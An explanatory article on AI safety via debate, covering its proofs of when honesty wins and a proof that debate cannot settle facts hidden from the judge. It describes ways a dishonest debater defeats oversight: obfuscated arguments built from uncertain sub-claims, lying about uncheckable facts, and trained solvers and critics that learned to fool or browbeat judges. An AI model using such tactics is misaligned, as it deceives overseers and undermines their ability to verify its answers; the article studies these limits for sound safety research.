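# Unverifiable factual claims in AI debate and the guarantee that honesty wins

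## The debate game and what its guarantee promises

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer truthfully when their supervisors cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model, and training rewards the debater the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI.

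Debate responds to a limit of ordinary training by human feedback. A person who can't steer a robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one and reward it. But nobody can judge at a glance a thousand-page proof or a long legal contract, where one bad clause may be buried among thousands of good ones. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Debate is one answer, and it is unusual in having theorems to support it. Under stated conditions, a debater who tells the truth wins.

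One of those conditions is that the judge can check the claim that finally decides the dispute. Many disputes depend on something the debaters know and the judge has no way to find out.

### The game

The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each learns to maximise its chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour "the agent who said the most useful true thing". After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

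The running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

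A debate leaves out most of what bears on the question. Neither debater mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, and a debater who switches to Hawaii has conceded the point and should lose. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path down it. The path is informative because two strong opponents chose it. If Bob had a better objection on another branch, he would have raised it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who doesn't understand the moves can still count the score at the end and learn something about how good they were.

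The proposal rests on the 2018 paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false answer needs support from further statements, some of them also false, and the opponent only has to expose one of the false ones. If the claim holds, training a system against a copy of itself should favour honesty. This method, called self-play, made the program AlphaZero superhuman at Go. The copy has the same knowledge as the liar and is rewarded for exposing the lie. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Both may argue for the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

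Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as an empirical question, to be settled separately for each setting. They also worry that training might cycle. Both debaters could become honest and, without practice, forget how to expose lies, so that the first to start lying again would win.

Recent training runs give the idea partial support. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, a second criticized the solutions, and a language model judged them. A solver trained against the judge alone learned to fool it, and its real accuracy peaked early and then fell. Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between that peak and the peak reached by training on the correct answers. The critic also began to use bold type, capital letters and claims of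 catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, and the team had to cap the length of its visible output to keep accuracy from collapsing. Another 2026 experiment, *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, imitated training by sampling many outputs and keeping the best. Improving both sides did no measurably better than improving the answering side against a fixed critic. So an opponent seems to help, at least on problems of this kind, but the case for self-play is weaker than the Go analogy suggests. Unlike the 2018 design, these games also give the critic a fixed side.

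### Completeness and soundness

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) aims to turn the hope that honesty wins into a claim that can be proved. It borrows two terms from the theory of interactive proofs, calling the debaters provers and the judge a verifier. For a yes-or-no question, one debater, Alice, argues for yes and the other, Bob, argues for no.

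Completeness concerns the cases where yes is true. It is the guarantee that Alice, defending the true answer honestly, wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. Soundness concerns the cases where yes is false. It is the guarantee that when Bob opposes honestly, Alice wins with probability at most *s*, whatever she says. The definition requires

1 ≥ *c* > ½ > *s* ≥ 0.

The guarantee must hold "whatever Bob does", even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power while the honest one is limited to a realistic amount. If *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, honesty always wins.

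A smaller gap between *c* and *s* is enough as long as they stay on opposite sides of one half, because the judge can hold the debate several times and go with the majority. If the honest side wins each debate with probability two thirds and the runs are independent, it wins the majority of fifteen debates about 91% of the time, and more debates bring that figure arbitrarily close to 100%. Without a gap, repetition doesn't help, because the judge accepts true and false claims equally often.

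Guarantees that honesty wins vary in strength. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest no matter how the other plays. The protocol it improves on guarantees only that for every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has some winning reply, which may depend in complicated ways on what Alice is doing. Li and colleagues argue that training finds dominant strategies more easily.

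Both kinds of theorem show that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. Debates in practice can also fail to meet the theorems' conditions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. The judge may also be unreliable. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a report from July 2026, describes critics that learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language. A weak judge rejected correct solutions more and more often during training, even though the solutions kept improving. These rejections were a failure of completeness in practice, and they happened in competition mathematics, where there was nothing to hide from the judge.

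### Oracles, queries and leaf claims

The theory models the source of the judge's verdicts as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in a single step. Formally, the oracle is a function from strings of bits to {0, 1}, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each question put to it is called a query. The model doesn't specify how the oracle reaches its answers, which makes it suitable for representing human judgment, since nobody can write that down as a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle stand for other outside sources, such as search results, camera or sensor readings, and the output of other software.

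The debaters may also query the oracle, but their queries stand for predictions, learned in training, of what a person would answer. The theory counts only the judge's queries, because only those take up a person's time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post on the same model, gives the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment, so each study considered requires at least one query. Answering all of these queries would take far too much of human experts' time. A good debate protocol gets the same answer while asking the experts very few questions.

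The debate game narrows the dispute until the judge can check it. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, illustrates this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says eight. Pressed for detail, the dishonest debater claims that five of them are no greater than 10, and the honest one says four. Pressed again, the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes from 6 to 10, and the honest one says there is only one. The winner of this last round wins the whole debate, and the judge can decide it by checking those five numbers, of which only 7 is prime.

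The claim about the numbers from 6 to 10 is a leaf claim, the last and smallest claim in a dispute, which the judge rules on without further argument. The name comes from picturing an argument as a tree that branches into ever smaller claims. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a human judge rules directly on the claim that remains when the debate reaches a set depth. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also places the questions for humans at the leaves.

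The honest debater can steer towards a false leaf claim, but this helps only if the judge then recognises the claim as false. UK AISI therefore lists good human input as a key assumption in its sketch of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe.

### Facts the judge cannot check

The 2018 paper contains a case where this fails. Irving and colleagues discuss questions too large to show anyone, such as one about a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky. They propose letting the debaters reveal small pieces of the picture, which works only if the pieces cannot be faked. They add that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

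Suppose Alice and Bob have both seen the coin toss. Alice says heads, Bob says tails, and one of them is lying. In the primes example, each demand for detail brought the dispute closer to something the judge could settle. But if Alice adds that the light was good and that she looked twice, Bob can say the same. The lie and the refutation each take one sentence, and the judge cannot tell them apart. The central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie fails for this question, as a short proof confirms.

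The coin example is more than a curiosity, because the vacation debate reached a claim of the same general type in only three statements. The claim that the passport will not arrive in time is an assertion about the world, and so is Bob's reply about expedited service. Whether honesty wins from there depends on what the judge can do with such assertions.

The judge can look up some facts. Bob's two-week figure may be one of them, if the passport office publishes its processing times and the rules let the judge read them. In the theory's terms, the judge can get the answer with a query that takes little effort. A debater who lies about it is relying on the judge not to check.

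Other facts take a lot of work to check. Deciding whether a study has a serious methodological flaw may take an expert a day, and checking every passage of a draft law may take a team of lawyers weeks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, the New York official who gained enormous power through a few key phrases in statutes, which legislators passed without understanding what those phrases would do. Anyone with enough legal knowledge could have found the phrases, but only by reading everything closely. Debate suits such cases because an opponent as skilled as Moses can point to the phrase, so the judge only has to check one passage.

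A hidden fact is one that the debaters know and the judge cannot check during the debate, even with more time or money. The unrevealed coin is a pure example. The vacation debate would contain a hidden fact if Alice and Bob had both read the passport office's internal file on this traveller and the judge could not see it.

The same fact can move from one of these groups to another when the rules change. One example is a physics question Barnes and colleagues encountered about the odd behaviour of slinky toys. Videos show definitively what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. A judge who may watch the video can check the fact, while one who reads only the debaters' text sees two opposite reports of it. The researchers decided to avoid such questions, saying that they neither expected nor required debate to work when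 a debater's only support is empirical evidence it cannot explain. That was sensible for a study of reasoning, but it means their physics debates provide little evidence about hidden facts.

An inference that the judge finds hard to follow is a different problem. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, before a judge who has never heard of a functor. The debaters agree that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree on whether it follows that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows basic mathematics can see that it does without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues admit that this may leave readers uneasy, and people may well be bad at judging inferences this way. But if the judge is confused, an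 honest debater can at least break the step into smaller ones.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes that possibility an explicit assumption. It adds a second oracle for what the debaters know, which can answer some queries to which the human oracle returns "I don't know". It then supposes that a program can break each of those queries into a longer series of steps that people can judge. Human judgment and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so the version people can judge should need at most polynomially more steps, meaning some fixed power of the original number. That can still be far too many for the AI to write out in full. The argument is reasonable for conclusions that the debaters worked out, but it does not apply to the coin. They learned how it landed by looking, and no series of steps starting from what the judge has will produce the answer.

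In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano draw a related distinction between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge learned from data. They say debate mainly verifies the first kind. Much expert knowledge falls between the two, as when a physicist distrusts an approach after seeing hundreds of similar problems but can't explain why. The same post describes the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater loses in that case because it doesn't know where the flaw is. When the dispute is over a hidden fact, the honest debater knows which statement is false and says so, but the judge still has only its word against the other debater's.

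## How the proofs use a judge who can check the last claim

In all the theorems that support debate, the debaters narrow their dispute until the judge can check what is left. This narrowing works for any subject, but the judge can't check a claim about facts they have no way to see.

### Counting primes and counting patients

Barnes and colleagues ended their prime-counting debate at a range of five numbers. Irving and colleagues describe a version that runs down to a single number. Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and in each half. Bob picks a half where he says she is lying. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on.

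There are eight primes up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Suppose Alice says there are nine.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 | 5 up to 10, 4 above | 1 to 10 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 up to 5, 2 above | 6 to 10 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 8, 1 above | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 9, 0 at 10 | 9 |

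Alice is left defending the claim that 9 is prime. The judge notices that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses.

Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere and ended up defending 15, for example, but she has to put it somewhere. If her halves don't add up to her total, the judge can see that by adding them. If they do add up and the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, because two correct counts add up to a correct total. Bob, who knows the true counts, can then always point to a false half. If Alice is honest, both halves are right every time, so whatever Bob disputes leads to a true leaf claim.

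The method requires little work from the judge, who does some addition and tests one number at the end. Doubling the range adds one round, so a million numbers take about 20 rounds, and all the numbers of up to 1,000 bits take about 1,000 rounds.

Now suppose a company has run a drug trial with 20 patients and has not published the results. Both debaters have read the records, but the judge has not. Eight patients recovered, and by coincidence they were patients 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Alice says that nine recovered.

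The debate follows the table above line by line. Alice claims five recoveries among the first ten patients, two among patients 6 to 10, and one among patients 9 and 10. She then has to defend the claim that patient 9 recovered. Bob correctly says that patient 9 did not recover, but the judge can't check this as they could with 3 × 3, because the answer is in a file that only the debaters have read.

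Bob made no mistake here, and the judge could check every sum. Recursion only narrows a dispute, in this case from a whole trial to one line of one record. The judge must still be able to check that last claim, which is so easy with primes that it hardly looks like an assumption. Where Alice chooses to lie also matters more than it did before, because if a question mixes facts the judge can check with facts the judge can't, she will lie about one the judge can't check.

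### Alternating choices

The general theorem, DEBATE = PSPACE, covers far more than counting. To state it, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question. The problems *H* could solve alone form the class P. If one AI system may propose a solution and *H* only has to check it, the class is NP. A large sudoku is an example, since the grid is hard to fill in but easy to check.

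Adding an opponent extends the reach further. Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and *H* rules on the exchange. Alice can be sure of winning if there is some *x* that survives every possible *y*. More rounds give a longer chain of the same kind:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Here *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice makes the ∃ choices and Bob makes the ∀ choices.

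A small example shows how the winner depends on whether the statement is true. Each player chooses 0 or 1. The statement "for every *y* there is an *x* equal to it" is true, and Alice wins its game because Bob chooses *y* first and she copies him. The statement "there is an *x* equal to every *y*" is false, and Bob wins its game because Alice has to choose *x* first and he picks the other digit. In both games the judge only has to compare two digits.

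PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and running a deterministic simulation for exponentially many steps. A textbook theorem shows that each problem in PSPACE can be written as a chain of alternating choices with a polynomial-time *H* at the end. Alice has a good choice at every turn, whatever Bob does, if the resulting statement is true, and Bob has the same advantage if it is false. Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work through all possible debates one after another, reusing the same space. Irving and colleagues offer these results as an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

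The judge acts only once in this proof, by computing *H* after the last choice. But whether each earlier move is good or bad depends entirely on what *H* will return. If computing *H* requires patient 9's record and the judge doesn't have it, the game has no result, and the argument about who has the winning choices fails.

According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge has to read very little. The paper describes a problem as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, that is log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

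Some gates take their inputs directly from the problem's data, and to check those the judge must read the data itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if the right answer depends on every bit of the data, the judge's decision rule must too. So the judge reads only a few bits in any one debate, but must be able to read whichever bits are in dispute. In the trial, the judge needs just one record, and it could be any of the twenty.

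### Giving everyone the same oracle

So far *H* has been a program that someone could write out in full. The theory uses an oracle because a human judge can't be written out this way. This raises the question of whether the theorems still hold with an oracle. Complexity theorists say that a result relativises if it stays true when every party can query the same oracle, whichever oracle that is.

DEBATE = PSPACE relativises because the proof doesn't depend on how the oracle works. The players still make alternating choices, but some of those choices now spell out a question for the oracle, which the judge asks while computing *H*. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* states the underlying fact that logical formulas with alternating choices and oracle queries capture exactly what PSPACE can do with that oracle. The memory-limited machine must be barred from asking exponentially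 long questions, because the judge wouldn't have time to write them down.

Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can convince a verifier, who may ask questions and toss coins, of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. This result, IP = PSPACE, is the most famous theorem about interactive proofs. It does not relativise, but taken at face value it makes the second debater unnecessary.

Shamir's proof turns logical formulas into polynomials. "*x* and *y*" becomes the product *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The formulas then make sense for numbers other than 0 and 1, so the verifier can test the prover's claims at randomly chosen numbers. A false claim about a polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, so a random test is very likely to expose it. An oracle blocks this method because it is defined only for inputs written in 0s and 1s. An oracle that records whether patient 9 recovered,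 for example, has no value for a patient whose number has a 5 among its binary digits. Fortnow supports this explanation by showing that IP = PSPACE holds for oracles that come with a suitable algebraic extension.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that no cleverer proof can get round the obstacle, because the one-prover theorem is false for almost all oracles. The problem it used, which is close to the patient count, is to decide whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. The verifier has time to ask about only a tiny share of these strings, so there must be some string that it rarely asks about.

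Changing the oracle's answer on that string alone flips the correct answer between odd and even. The prover can behave exactly as before, so the change affects the verifier only if it queries that string, which it does with probability at most one third. If the verifier accepted a true claim with probability above two thirds before the change, it will accept the same claim, now false, with probability above one third. The definition of an interactive proof forbids this, so the verifier must fail on one of the two oracles.

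In a clinical trial with a million patients, a judge may be able to open only a few records. If a company representative argues alone and misreports one patient, the judge will almost certainly miss the lie. An opponent who has read the records can name that patient, and the judge can then expose the lie by opening one record. The opponent tells the judge where the lie is, but the judge still has to open the record.

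Researchers who work on debate treat relativisation as a requirement. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the alignment team at UK AISI, where Irving now works, as holding that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. Irving's reason, also given in his paper with Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that developers can ask a person a question but can't express the person's judgment as polynomials. The requirement is only a rule of thumb. *How to Avoid Debate* finds one-prover proofs for computations that can tolerate a few wrong oracle answers, though the odd-or-even question isn't one of them.

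The requirement is sensible, but it covers only the case where everyone gets the oracle, because that is what relativising means. Fortnow warns about what he calls partial relativizations, where some parties to a theorem get the oracle and others don't. True theorems can then appear to fail merely because someone lacks access. A hidden fact creates this kind of arrangement, since both debaters can query the oracle and the judge cannot. So the fact that DEBATE = PSPACE relativises doesn't guarantee that it holds when a fact is hidden from the judge.

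### Doubly-efficient debate

Even when the judge can check everything, the 2018 theorem's guarantee that honesty wins is of little practical use if no real system can carry out the honest strategy. The theorem puts no limit on how much computing the honest debater needs. To win the prime-counting game for numbers of up to 1,000 bits, Bob has to know the true count in every half-range, and the best known methods would take longer than the age of the universe to find those counts.

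In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, which removes this weakness for a large class of problems. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge must work efficiently.

Formally, a (*P*, *V*, *q*)-debate protocol consists of three programs, *A* for Alice, *B* for Bob and *V* for the judge, together with an oracle *O*. In round *i* Alice sends a message that depends on the question *x* and on everything both sides have said so far:

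*a*ᵢ = *A*ᴼ(*x*, *a*₁, *b*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ₋₁).

Bob's message has the same form, with *B* in place of *A*. At the end the judge computes *V*ᴼ(*x*, *a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two full sets of messages. The result is 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. The superscript *O* means that a program can query the oracle *O*, which is the same for both debaters and the judge. The honest debaters run in time at most *P*. The judge runs in time at most *V* and makes at most *q* queries. The protocol must also be complete and sound.

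The simplest protocol that meets the definition works on a transcript. Suppose Alice claims that a program *M*, which takes *T* steps and may query the oracle, outputs 1.

1. Alice writes out a transcript of the whole run, with one entry for each step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and carries out that one step, asking the oracle if the step is a query. If Alice's entry is right she wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

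If *M* outputs 1, Alice writes the true transcript and wins whichever step Bob names, because every entry is correct. If *M* outputs 0, any transcript that ends in 1 must contain an error. The entries before the first error are correct, so the wrong entry doesn't follow from them. Bob finds that entry by running *M* himself, and the judge confirms the error. The honest debater always wins, so *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.

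Each debater needs time O(*T* log *T*), meaning at most a constant multiple of *T* log *T*, which is barely more than solving the problem in the first place. The judge makes at most one query, whether the program takes a thousand steps or a billion. (The protocol lets the judge look up selected entries in a transcript too long to read, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count as part of a wider device called cross-examination.)

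Theorem 5.1 of the 2023 paper gives a shorter debate, which the judge can read in full. Alice describes the complete state of *M*'s memory halfway through the run, and Bob says whether the lie is in the first half or the second. They keep halving until they reach two states that are one step apart, and the judge checks that step. This is the same method as in the prime count, applied to the history of a program instead of the number line. A run of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The debaters need O(*T* log *T*) time. The judge needs O(*S* log *T*) time, where *S* is the amount of memory *M* uses, and a constant number of queries, O(1).

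For the drug trial, *M* could be the instruction to go through the patients, ask whether each one recovered and keep a running total. To reach a total of nine, Alice must either get a sum wrong or write "yes" beside someone who did not recover. Bob names the entry for patient 9. If the oracle includes the records, the judge asks it about patient 9, and Bob wins every time. Otherwise, the judge can't carry out step 3.

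Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to tasks where Alice has to come up with something herself, such as a plan with a written justification. She writes her proposal first, and the debate is then about a program that checks it. Alice or Bob could submit patient 9's record as part of the argument, but this would settle the trial only if the checking program could tell a real record from a forged one. If it can't, both debaters can submit a record.

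Human judges also disagree, so the main theorem of the 2023 paper allows the oracle's answers to vary at random. In the review of caffeine studies, Alice might state that three quarters of experts would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob challenges this, the judge puts the question to a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. The guarantee is weaker here, since Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when she is right and at most 2/5 when she is wrong.

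This version also requires that the result not be too sensitive to changes in the oracle. If every probability in the oracle shifts by at most some small amount, the probability that the program outputs 1 must shift by less than *K* times that amount. An average over a population easily meets this requirement, but the odd-or-even question does not, because one changed answer flips the outcome. The number of queries grows with *K*² and does not depend on the length of the task, but it can still be large. With *K* equal to 1, the protocol as written has the judge draw about 20 million samples to settle one challenge. That figure comes from the constants in the proof and is not a practical proposal.

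### What the judge can ask the oracle

The oracle explicitly covers search results and sensor readings as well as opinions, so the theorems apply to facts about the world, provided the judge can query them too.

The version of the paper published in 2024 adds a warning that the debaters' own queries are only predictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not assume that a debater will report its prediction truthfully. They want the judge to ask actual people, because a prediction by the system being trained would provide no assurance.

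The same distinction applies to a thermometer. The debaters may know the temperature because they have seen the reading or can predict it, but the judge has to read the thermometer. A reading that Alice quotes in a message is one more entry in her transcript, not a query, and it may be false.

The proof still works for the unpublished trial if the judge asks someone who hasn't seen the file whether patient 9 recovered, because that person's answer serves as the oracle's answer. But the program then adds up what people would guess about each patient instead of counting recoveries, and the debater who best predicts those guesses wins. If people say no whenever they haven't seen a record, the theorem guarantees that the debate will settle on a count of zero, even if some patients recovered.

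Brown-Cohen and colleagues recognise that real judgments contain errors, but leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers either an arbitrary set of queries of limited size or a random set wrongly. Queries about hidden facts look more like the arbitrary set, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward them.

Training matters even more because the plan is to use the trained system without a human judge. The debate still runs, and users trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't point out a flaw. Bob learns to object by winning debates that way in training. If the judge could never confirm Bob's objections about patient records, Bob had little reason to learn to make them.

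### The obfuscated arguments problem

A better-known difficulty in debate theory can look like the problem of unverifiable claims. In the prime count, Bob could always point to the false half because he knew the true count for each half. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often keep the honest one from knowing where the flaw is, even though the judge could check it if it were pointed out.

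Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater can show that it does, using a test that shows a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* of a suitable size and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could use that ability to factor RSA-2048, which nobody is known to have done.

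Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the judge might learn to distrust arguments that look like it. They also use formal logic to give a general method for defending a false claim *F*. The dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. Each can then be defended in the same way. To defend *A*, the debater picks another uncertain statement *B*, and asserts "if *B*, then *A*" and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A*". After two levels there are four claims, and after ten there are 1,024, with only one false in each case. An honest debater who has to guess will pick the false one about once in a thousand tries.

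The recipe does not need formal logic. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments looked similar. They had worked out two of these less than halfway, and each already had around 30 claims, with the biggest disagreement over any leaf claim being roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf claim, which they thought was unreasonable to expect. So even a judge who can check the last claim may not be able to check it precisely enough to side with the honest debater.

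The loss is severe. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. These are roughly the problems where a single prover can write out a full argument of reasonable length for a judge to check with the help of random numbers. Doubly-efficient debate stays within this limit. It avoids obfuscation because the honest debater can run the entire program and check each entry in the transcript against that run.

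The problem returns when an argument made of steps people can judge would be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a recursive protocol for such cases, in which Alice gives a short argument whose steps only the debaters can judge, then expands only the step Bob disputes. She can fill the short argument with questions neither debater knows the answer to. To argue that a number like RSA-2048 is prime, for example, she can divide the possible factors into many intervals and write "no factor here" beside each. Bob knows that at least one of these labels is false, but he has to search the intervals one by one to find it, which uses up all the time that recursion was supposed to save.

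Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025) and Li and colleagues deal with the problem for arguments that don't depend on a few small errors. Neither protocol changes what the judge is assumed to be able to do. Li and colleagues say that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgment as a black-box oracle, and their own theory gives the debaters and the judge the same oracle.

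More computing power helps Bob against an obfuscated argument because he can search more intervals, and once he finds the one containing the factor, the judge can confirm it with a single division. It doesn't help him in the dispute over patient 9, where he has nothing left to search for.

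## Why debate cannot settle a fact hidden from the judge

Bob has read the trial records and knows that patient 9 did not recover. A short proof shows that no protocol can let him reliably establish this to a judge who has no access to the record, even with more rounds or harsher questioning of Alice.

### The same debate in two worlds

Imagine two possible worlds. Patient 9 recovered in world 1 but not in world 0, and everything the judge can look up is the same in both. The debaters have read the record, so they know which world they are in. Alice always argues that the patient recovered, so she is honest in world 1 and lying in world 0. Bob always argues the opposite.

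A protocol that guarantees that the honest side wins must include an honest strategy for each debater. A strategy is a rule for what to say next after any exchange, and it may include random choices. Let *A*₁ be Alice's honest strategy in world 1 and *B*₀ be Bob's honest strategy in world 0. The derivation below uses only the definitions of completeness and soundness.

1. In world 1, Alice plays *A*₁. Bob is lying and plays *B*₀, so he talks exactly as he would if he had read that the patient did not recover. By completeness, Alice wins with probability at least *c*.
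2. In world 0, Bob plays *B*₀. Alice is lying and plays *A*₁. By soundness, Alice wins with probability at most *s*.
3. The same two strategies meet in both worlds, and any query the judge makes gets the same answer. The judge therefore sees the same transcripts equally often, and Alice wins with the same probability *p* in both worlds.

So *c* ≤ *p* ≤ *s*. But a debate protocol needs *c* > ½ > *s*, so no protocol can settle whether patient 9 recovered.

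Adding rounds or using a smarter judge doesn't help. The liar runs the honest strategy on a record with one entry changed, which takes about as much computing time as arguing honestly. So even a guarantee that covers only liars with realistic computing power fails.

A weaker guarantee also fails. Suppose the honest debater has no single strategy that beats every lie, but has a winning reply to each strategy the liar might choose. Debate is a zero-sum game, and the judge's verdict depends only on what the debaters say, not on which world they are in. If the debaters can randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the game a single value, the chance of winning that Alice can secure against best play. That value is the same in both worlds, so it can't be above one half when she is honest and below one half when she is lying, as the guarantee would require.

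Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) use the same method to prove a theorem in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, where they ask whether a company could prove that its drug molecule passes a set of laboratory tests without revealing the molecule's structure. They model the tests as a table with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each test, and fill in the results at random. A cheating company picks a row, pretends that this molecule passed every test, and otherwise behaves like an honest company. The judge can catch it only by ordering a test on that molecule, which requires knowing the structure, so any judge who can reliably catch a cheating company must learn the structure that an honest company wants to keep secret.

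Chiesa and colleagues extend the result to debates in which only the honest side knows the secret. Their judge may order any test but doesn't know which molecule to name, whereas the judge in the trial knows which patient to ask about but has nobody to ask. The theorem no longer applies if the laboratory signs its results cryptographically, because a liar can't forge the signature.

### If the judge sometimes learns the fact

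Suppose the judge gets to see patient 9's record with probability at most *q*. Until that happens the two worlds look identical, so it happens equally often in both. Whenever the judge doesn't see the record, the chance of each verdict is also the same in both. Alice's chances of winning in the two worlds can therefore differ by at most *q*, which gives

*c* − *s* ≤ *q*.

A judge can reach this limit by ruling for the truth if they see the record and tossing a fair coin if they don't. The honest debater then wins with probability ½ + *q*/2. If *q* is 10%, the honest debater wins 55% of the time and the liar wins 45%.

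Repeating the debate helps if each repetition gives the judge a separate chance to see the record. With a 10% chance each time, the judge will see it at least once in 22 debates about 90% of the time. But if the 10% is the chance that a court unseals the trial's records, the court's decision applies to every repetition, and the judge's chance of seeing the record stays at 10% however many debates are held.

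If the judge never sees the record, debate can't guarantee better accuracy than the judge had at the start. Suppose that most patients on this drug recover, so the judge begins 70% confident that patient 9 did. A judge who ignores the debate and always answers yes will be right 70% of the time. To see that listening can't do better against these liars, let π be the initial probability of yes and *p* the probability that the judge rules yes. Since *p* is the same in both worlds, the judge is right with probability

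π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*),

which is never more than the larger of π and 1 − π. With a 10% chance of seeing the record, the best possible figure rises from 70% to 73%.

Subtle hints from the debaters don't change this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) measures how many bits of information a transcript reveals about a hidden variable. It shows that a debater can hint at such a variable by slightly shading its probability estimates and still win, and that these hints can add up over many rounds. But in the dispute over patient 9, the liar can drop the same hints that an honest debater would drop in the other world, so by this measure the transcript reveals zero bits about the patient.

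These are limits on what a protocol can guarantee against the best possible liar. A less skilled liar may still lose, and only experiments can show how skilled real liars are.

### What the judge can still decide

The derivation works for any question whose answer differs between two worlds that look the same to the judge. So debate can settle a question only if the answers to the judge's possible queries determine the answer to that question. When they do, the theorems for a shared oracle apply, within their limits on time and memory.

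The judge can sometimes establish an answer that no single query returns. Suppose the regulator has published that eight of the trial's twenty patients recovered, and the judge can telephone any patient except patient 9. Eight of the other nineteen recovered, so the judge could work out that patient 9 did not, without opening the record.

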